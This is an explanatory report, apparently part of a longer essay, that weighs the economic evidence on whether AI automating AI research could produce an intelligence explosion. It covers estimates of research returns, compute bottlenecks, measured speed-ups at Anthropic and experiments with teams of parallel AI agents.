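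The measure of progress matters because the threshold of 1 applies only if doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. Halving the computing power needed to train a model does not directly double that number, because running the finished model takes a separate amount of computing power. Epoch AI acknowledges that, for this reason, its figures for image recognition and reinforcement learning are not an exact match.

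In 2025 Ho and Whitfill criticised the data behind all such estimates, including their own. They had measured research on language models by counting papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields. Many language models use residual connections, for example, a technique that owes much to computer vision research. They also tried measuring research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power, which ignores the academic research that OpenAI benefits from. Academic research has probably grown more slowly. If so, total research effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

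The choice between these measures can change the conclusion. Counting papers gives an r of 1.89 for language models, but the figures Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI give about 0.96. The data on output are also poor. Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although models that reason at length before answering may have sped up the improvement.

They also doubt that the idea production function applies to an intelligence explosion at all. Economists developed it for economies that grow by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion could increase research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. Most models of an explosion also describe AI systems becoming more numerous, while people who worry about one usually imagine them becoming smarter, and nobody knows how many additional researchers a given gain in intelligence is equivalent to.

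### How judgment enters the estimates

Forethought's 2025 report put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4, partly because estimates of training efficiency miss improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, as well as new models' ability to do things that old ones could not. The report then lowered its range to about 0.5 to 2, because the hardware available for experiments and new kinds of algorithms would no longer keep growing.

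Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives its reasoning step by step, starting from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
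| No larger hardware opens up new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over research | 1.2 |

The result is close to 1, and several of the adjustments change r by much more than the result's distance from 1. The first, for example, doubles r, based on small machine learning experiments (which suggested a factor of 1.7) and studies of human productivity (2.5). Without it, r would be about 0.86 even before the last adjustment. The report uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and puts the probability of acceleration at about 60%. These estimates are a reasonable summary of its evidence but depend heavily on its authors' judgment.

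### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, does not assume that AI does all the research. An explosion in the model requires both capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the work it does on them per unit of computing power) to improve fast enough:

**efficiency returns = λ × η / β > 1**

**capability returns = λ × μ / ((1 − σ) × β) > 1**

η is the percentage by which efficiency rises when the level of AI technology rises by one percent. μ is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do falls. σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

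The efficiency condition is the usual requirement that r exceed 1, applied to the cost of running AI researchers. If r is not above 1, the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to offset the depletion of ideas.

The capability condition concerns the tasks left for people. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output in the model cannot exceed

**output of the human staff alone / (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))**

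Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, so halving the share of human-only tasks raises this ceiling 5.9-fold. The capability condition requires the ceiling to rise faster than research becomes harder. A σ closer to 1 makes the condition easier to meet, because AI can then better make up for slow human work.

Neither λ nor β has to be known to estimate these returns. If research effort and technology both grow at constant rates, the growth of technology multiplied by β equals the growth of research effort multiplied by λ. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

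**efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort**

**capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)**

Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. The continuous growth rates are 0.86 for staff and 0.92 for efficiency, and dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Doubling research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling in efficiency needed to sustain progress.

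Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but Tadepalli could not use these ratings because the company publishes only overall shares. He instead uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023, time horizons have doubled about every 131 days.

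To convert the time horizon into a share of tasks, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and no longer ones. He then estimates how working time is spread over tasks of different lengths, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to computing power. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

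Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing every input from a range of plausible values.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns above 1 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns above 1 | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both, causing an explosion | | | 49% |

Efficiency returns alone were too low for an explosion in 37% of the simulations, capability returns alone in 7%, and both in another 7%. The other 49% produced an explosion, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of one, because the data are too poor to support a precise estimate. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations. At the central estimates, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

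### What drives the uncertainty

Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The estimate of efficiency growth combines four sources with very different results. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the most relevant one, which tracks the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it gives a growth rate of 1.17, but it covers only a few models that anyone can download, over a short period. Two older estimates, from training language models and image recognition systems, are 0.99 and 0.92.

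The fourth estimate is only 0.09. Researchers retrained old models with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from innovations that greatly improved efficiency only when combined with far more computing power. If software progress without growing hardware were this slow, efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and an explosion would be impossible in the model. The price data alone give returns of about 1.4.

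The growth of research effort may be more uncertain than the simulations allow for. Tadepalli varies it between 0.64 and 1.15. The upper figure counts computing power for experiments as part of research effort and gives efficiency returns of 0.8. But he also mentions that research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year. If leading companies benefit from all of that research, as Ho and Whitfill's criticism suggests, efficiency returns could be above 4. The simulations leave out this possibility, so their 49% figure could be too low, although other factors could make it too high.

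The capability estimate also relies on a long extrapolation. Tadepalli estimated how common long tasks are from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects can last for months. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clear goals, which much real research lacks. Including tasks of more than one hour would reduce the central estimate of capability returns to about 1.4, which is still above 1.

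This model counts better work on a task that AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, even if AI becomes far better than any person at choosing research directions. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out explosions caused by superhuman research judgment. It also never reaches full automation and leaves out computing power for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model is most useful for showing which measurements would settle the question.

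### How far software can improve

Returns to research, r, cannot stay above 1 forever. Every intellectual task must require some minimum amount of computing power, so r must fall to zero when software reaches that minimum. How long an explosion lasts therefore depends on how far the first fully automated researchers are from this limit.

Forethought's second report compares AI training with human learning to estimate how much more efficient the training could become. It estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations and assumes that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28. Allowing for uncertainty, AI training could become 100 to a million times as efficient before it matched human learning.

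Human learning could itself be far from the limit. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells but receives relatively little data in a lifetime, much of it irrelevant to a researcher's work. Brain cells also communicate slowly, and each connection changes mainly in response to its neighbours. The report's guess is that these and other constraints leave room for a further 10^4- to 10^10-fold improvement, for a total of 10^6 to 10^16, a range the report calls a massive uncertainty. These gains would be much larger than any Epoch AI has documented, such as a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency for one language model over three years.

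In the report's simulations, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. Under the median estimates, r starts at 1.2 and software can improve 10^11-fold before reaching the limit. After software has improved about 70-fold, r has fallen to 1 and progress begins to slow. Even at the start, progress accelerates only gently, with each doubling taking about 97% as long as the last, because the report assumes strongly diminishing returns to parallel research.

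Most of the speed in this scenario comes from AI taking over research from humans. The report imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that λ is 0.6 and that thinking and computing power for experiments each contribute half of software progress. The additional copies would then multiply the pace of progress by 2.8 and the faster thinking by 5.5, for a combined factor of 15. Surveys of AI researchers gave speed-ups of 10 to 28 times, but one of them had only five participants. The report uses a more cautious median of 8.

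They estimate a probability of about 60% that an explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress ten years into one. These are years of progress from software and hardware combined. Software has recently contributed about half, so three years of overall progress in one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. An initial speed-up of 8 would be enough without any further acceleration, as long as progress did not slow down much during the year. The size of the initial speed-up therefore matters more for the first year than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

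### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Current AI systems do part of the research, so some of the feedback should already be visible. Estimates of its strength differ partly because they measure different things, such as faster coding, more productive staff or faster progress overall.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gathered several estimates of how much AI speeds up work before making its latest forecast. A METR study found that AI made software developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated an average speed-up of 4 times. But people can easily overestimate their own speed-up, and an employee who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for experiments.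 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, settled on a factor of 2 for coding.

Experiments can avoid relying on people's impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning AI models. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the newer model helped more. But the pilot compared two models rather than AI with no AI, and it used only one task, whose result is easy to measure.

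METR also studied the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, along with employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025.

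Lorica reports that different ways of combining the tests give speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from other companies reduces the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where progress may be faster than in open-ended research.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

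METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast. This factor is roughly 2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Diminishing returns to parallel research are one reason. If λ is 0.5, making progress 1.7 times as fast requires 2.9 times as much research effort. If Anthropic's employees were four times as productive, as they estimated in April, the same speed-up would imply a λ of about 0.4. But the productivity and speed-up figures come from different months and methods, and delays other than diminishing returns could also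 explain why progress sped up less than productivity rose.

### From a speed-up to an explosion

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic defines such acceleration as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. By her naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

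The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts sharply. Its previous models had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In the update, the forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

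Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which give different dates. They get mid-2028 by extrapolating employees' own estimates of their speed-up, and late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's figures on automated tasks. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations in which AI currently speeds up progress 1.7 times. The forecast is later when they also require a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those simulations than in most of the others. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change in the forecasts, so an error in its estimate would affect many of the forecasts.

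A measured speed-up is not evidence that r is above 1. If λ is 0.9 and β is 1.2, r is below 1, but progress at Anthropic could still become twice as fast because AI systems had added enough research effort. That speed-up would fade once automation was complete and the hardware stopped growing. Mowshowitz notes that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is only weak evidence against a low r, because Anthropic's researchers have not yet had to work with a fixed amount of computing power.

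## Steps that cannot be run in parallel

Models of an intelligence explosion usually assume that λ doesn't change with the number of researchers. With a constant λ, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. Suppose 100 engineers would need five years to double the productivity of a robot factory. The idea production function implies that 1.7 billion engineers could do it in ten minutes if λ is 0.75, and that seven trillion could if λ is 0.5. Trammell, who uses a robot factory as his example, thinks no number of today's engineers could do this. They would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds.

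A constant λ may still work well for a doubling of the workforce, but it becomes a problem when forecasters apply it to a workforce thousands of times larger.

### Waiting time and Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate how much a task speeds up when only part of it can go faster. If a share w of a project's time is waiting that nothing can shorten, and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

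**speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)**

If 10% of a project's time is waiting and the rest of the work becomes a hundred times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2, times as fast. However fast the rest becomes, the project can never become more than ten times as fast. The table assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of everything except the waiting.

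| Researchers, compared with today | Speed of the project | Effect of doubling the researchers again | λ for that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 times | 1.82 times | 0.86 |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 1.31 times | 0.39 |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 1.04 times | 0.06 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 1.004 times | 0.006 |

An economist who watched this project double its staff would estimate λ at 0.86. From that value, the economist would predict that a thousandfold increase in staff would make progress 380 times as fast, but it would actually be 9.9 times as fast.

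Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by preparing for every result. Suppose each experiment has two possible outcomes, and the outcome determines which experiment should come next. Three rounds then take three experiments, one after another. A company could instead simultaneously run all seven experiments that might be needed. But ten rounds would take 1,023 simultaneous experiments, and twenty would take more than a million, so each doubling of the company's resources saves only about one more round.

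### Technology for dividing up research

The share of time spent waiting can also change. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would let engineers test many changes at once instead of stopping the assembly line for each one. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. They include anything that helps researchers divide up work, carry it out at the same time and combine the results, such as the software Anthropic has developed to coordinate teams of AI agents. In his model,

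**effective research effort = research inputs or parallelization technology, whichever is scarcer**

If a company has 10,000 AI researchers but its tools can coordinate only 1,000, it progresses no faster than it would with 1,000. Better tools raise that limit, but developing them is itself a research problem.

Trammell distinguishes three cases once AI does all the research:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow. The ceiling then makes no difference, and the usual models are right.
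2. It improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier. An explosion still happens, but more slowly.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

In the earlier example, which used the idea production function with a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.3, each doubling of software doubled the number of AI researchers. Suppose the company now has more AI researchers than its tools can coordinate.

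| Rise in the ceiling when software doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 0.87 times | explosion as before |
| 1.75 times | 0.93 times | slower explosion |
| 1.52 times | 1.00 times | steady exponential growth |
| 1.25 times | 1.10 times | progress slows down |

To keep growth steady after software doubles, research effort must rise by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is only slightly above 1, this factor is just under 2, so the ceiling can rise only slightly more slowly than software. With an r of 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency returns, the ceiling would have to rise by a factor of at least 1.91 with each doubling of software.

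Trammell sees two sources of such ceilings in AI research. One is that experiments have steps that must happen in order. In a training run, for example, many calculations need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips. Even with unlimited money, a company could not avoid these steps by trying every possible model. If each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

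The other source is coordination, which limits how many AI researchers can usefully work together at once. AI systems that communicated better could raise this limit a great deal, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers, so a shortage of researchers was the more important limit. If he is right, historical data are little help in estimating the ceiling, because research rarely reached it. The data could still rule out an explosion with fixed inputs. In his model, as in the usual ones, such an explosion cannot happen if AI software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown. If software has improved faster, an explosion also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises.

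He still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion, but argues that the usual evidence is incomplete, especially for predicting when. This is reasonable, although nobody has yet measured how fast the ceiling rises. Using the scarcer of two quantities is also a simplification, because a real organisation would probably become less efficient gradually as it approached its limit.

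### Computing power as a second input

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed, each researcher has fewer chips for experiments.

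Whether this stops progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a standard production function:

**research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))**

K is computing power for experiments, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power. σ is the elasticity of substitution, as in Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how research effort changes if only labour increases and γ is 0.5.

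| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.00 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | unlimited | unlimited |

The column for a σ of 0.5 follows Amdahl's law, with experiments taking the place of waiting. Economists call the two inputs complements when σ is below 1, where the scarcer input caps output, and substitutes when σ is above 1, where enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

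Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion in each case, given here in this report's notation. If σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β, which is the familiar requirement that r exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is λ × (1 − γ) > β, because only part of research effort grows with the number of AI researchers. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

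In the middle case, an explosion can require a high r. METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI research is proportional to labour speed to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With the same hardware, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research. With a γ of 0.45, an explosion requires an r above 1.82 instead of 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89, barely above that threshold.

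A σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration when β is positive, but it can still allow a large temporary speed-up. If γ and σ are both 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort. With the same γ, the limit is 16-fold if σ is 0.8 and 512-fold if it is 0.9. Knowing only that σ is below 1 is therefore not enough to predict the first few years after automation.

### Two opposite estimates

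To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest combination for the research it wanted to do. On that assumption, if computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company should use about σ% more of it per employee.

The paper estimates σ in two ways, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. The first measures experiments by the amount of computing power used and gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that more researchers could easily make up for fewer experiments. The second measures experiments by the number of training runs that computing power could support if each run were as large as those for the company's largest current models. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the paper's economic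 model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers is useless without more experiments.

The same behaviour can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the price of computing power halves relative to wages, and a company responds by using four times as much per employee. Quantity has doubled twice while the price has halved once, so σ is 2. But suppose the company's largest models now take eight times as much computing power to train. A full-size experiment then costs four times as much as before relative to wages, and the company can afford only half as many per employee. The price has doubled twice while quantity has halved once, so σ is 0.5.

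The first measure is better if small tests of ideas are enough, and the second is better if researchers must test ideas at close to full size. Whether small tests are enough is a technical question, and the economic data cannot show which is true.

Both estimates are also fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes, so the second estimate cannot show how companies adjusted that number. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a 90% share for experiments, which implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it could bias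 both estimates if the true ratio had changed.

The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power. In one of their checks, a different calculation lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. Their method also assumes that companies could hire staff and obtain chips freely at market prices, which is doubtful in an industry that grew so quickly. These estimates are too weak to justify assuming by default either that compute is a bottleneck or that it isn't.

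Changes in how researchers work with AI provide another kind of evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa points out that if coding had taken half of researchers' time and had to stay in fixed proportion to their other tasks, even instant coding would only let them double the other work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. He infers that σ between coding and other tasks is at least 0.5, assuming that AI made coding less than 23 times as fast and that staff still spend more than 17% of their time on it. Some of the additional code may be wordy or barely useful, which would weaken the inference. The estimate also concerns substitution between two kinds of labour, and thinking may be harder to substitute for experiments than for coding.

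### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

People who expect an explosion despite limited hardware often reply that AI researchers could learn more from each unit of computing power, for example by running smaller experiments. If researchers could predict how a method will work at full size from tests a thousandth as large, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model but note that a fixed gain of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion. When σ is below 1, the gain raises the ceiling on research effort but does not remove it. Removing the ceiling would require researchers to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

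Some important methods may be impossible to recognise in small tests. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss two breakthroughs whose benefits appear only at large scale: the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text. Researchers restricted to small experiments might have rejected both. This fits the earlier finding that most efficiency gains came from innovations that need far more computing power.

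More efficient software could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power as before, the same chips can train twice as many such models. Experiments and AI labour would then grow together, and a low σ would no longer stop progress. Whether an explosion occurs would again depend on whether r is above 1. But this works only if researchers can keep learning from models of the same ability. If every advance has to be tested on a more capable model than the last, the freed computing power goes into larger experiments instead of more of them.

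AI could also choose experiments better, an ability researchers call research taste. If one idea in twenty works, a hundred experiments produce five successes. If a researcher picks better ideas and one in five works, the same hundred experiments produce twenty successes, the same gain as having four times as many chips. Better choices also help with steps that must happen in order, because a project with fewer failed experiments needs fewer rounds.

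*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, suggests that AI systems are quickly getting better at it. The benefit of better choices, expressed as a multiple of computing power, doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests to measure general ability. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed a doubling every 8 points or so in the AI Futures Project's model. With the new figure, better choices alone caused accelerating progress in 88% of the model's simulations, up from 51%.

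This is the most direct evidence that AI can relax the limit on experiments, but the forecast extends the trend far beyond the systems tested. The trend also changed at GPT-5.2 and was fitted separately before and after that model, so it could change again.

### Acceleration that starts and stops

Because σ and the other quantities are so uncertain, Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback more directly. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reported speed-ups suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, although the figure seems to be rising.

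Better research taste could close much of this gap. A doubling every 4.6 points is about 15% per point. *TasteVal* multiplies this by the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. If that share were half, taste would contribute about 7.5% per point, on top of any gains from faster coding.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training faster than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose a model needs two processes that each use half of its computing power. If AI makes one need almost no computing power but cannot improve the other, the total falls by only about half. Some parts also have natural limits. Low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

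More hardware could remove some of these limits. Better AI brings in revenue, which companies can spend on more chips for experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly happening already. Computing power currently triples each year, and Kwa calculates that tripling it multiplies research effort by about 1.6, even if labour does not increase.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with feedback between different areas of research. In one simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over additional tasks quickly enough. But such an explosion relies on a growing economy, including factories that make more chips, so it would take longer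 than one that needs only better software.

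## Experiments that vary the number of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents can isolate the effect of adding researchers, which historical data cannot do. When a field doubles its staff, the newcomers differ from the people already there, the problems have changed since the last expansion, and nobody can rerun the same decade with the original staff. With AI agents, a company can put one copy of a model or a hundred on the same problem, all with the same ability and knowledge, and repeat the comparison as often as it can afford. Trammell has called for experiments of this kind, and several groups ran some in 2026.

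### A hundred agents on one problem

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Up to 100 agents, all copies of the fairly small model Qwen3.8-27B, worked on the same task, usually for 12 hours. The 12 tasks included speeding up programs for graphics chips, locating a source of groundwater pollution from measurements in wells, and filling the gaps in a computer-checked proof. A program scored each attempt, and only the best score counted.

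When the agents worked independently, returns fell quickly as more agents were added. Depending on the task, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that 100 agents achieved, and 50 agents achieved 81% to 100%. Going from 50 agents to 100 raised the best score by at most 15%, and on one task it didn't raise the score at all.

Wang and colleagues also put agents into teams of ten, whose members could post results and code on a shared forum. The table gives the best scores on six of the tasks.

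| Task | 10 independent agents | One team of ten | 100 independent agents | Ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Chip program for attention | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Classifying points in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
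| Chip program for text generation | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average across all 12. Much of that average gain came from the proof task, where the teams scored nearly three times as high. The average gain on the other eleven tasks was 12%.

Wang and colleagues tested a single team of 100 agents on four tasks. On all four, it did worse than ten teams of ten and worse than a single team of 64. On two, it also scored lower than the best of 100 agents who never communicated. Members of a team tend to copy whatever is working. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new solution within ten minutes. Such copying helps a small team but can leave a large one with a single approach.

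The decline beyond 64 agents is weak evidence about team size in general. Wang and colleagues ran these large teams at most twice per task. Large teams could also see only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts on the forum, while small teams could see the whole list, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline. The best size also varied by task, and two teams of 50 reached the maximum score at classifying points in a network.

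### Why several small teams won

The results follow fairly closely from the best-attempt law described earlier, with teams in place of individuals. If B agents form teams of k members, the law gives

**expected best score ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln(B/k))**

where μ is the average score of a team of that size and σ is the standard deviation of its scores. A hundred independent agents get the most from the second term because they make the most attempts, but their average is low. For one team of 100, B/k is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the second term disappears. The company gets one average result, however much the results of such teams vary.

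On the network task, a single agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten scored 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The best of 100 attempts lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of ten about 1.5, so the model predicts about 82 for 100 single agents and 92 for ten teams of ten. The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1.

The model correctly predicted whether teams or independent agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. Its predictions are poor when scores are far from normally distributed. When placing advertisements, many agents failed outright, which increased the standard deviation without making excellent results more likely. The model predicted that teams would score 28% lower than independent agents on this task, but they scored slightly higher.

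The measured scores are uncertain. Wang and colleagues ran about 100 single agents and ten or eleven teams for each task, so each score for the full budget is essentially the best result from one set of runs, and one lucky team could change it considerably.

Teams also helped less when the agents used a stronger model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams beat independent agents on three of eight tasks, tied on three and did slightly worse on two. On several of these tasks, a single agent already scored close to the maximum, which left little room for teams to improve the score.

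### Building on each other's results

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents and the time they had. Their system entered 30 past machine learning competitions with one to eight "subagents", each with its own graphics chip. A subagent takes one or two of the group's solutions so far, usually good ones, and tries to improve on them. The score is the system's percentile rank among the competition's entrants.

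| Subagents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without sharing solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

After three days, eight subagents that always started from scratch had done barely better than one subagent that built on its own earlier solutions. Eight subagents that shared solutions did much better. The gains from adding independent copies therefore leveled off in this experiment too, and most of the lasting benefit of having more subagents came from letting them build on each other's work.

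Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for N subagents after t hours:

**score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)**

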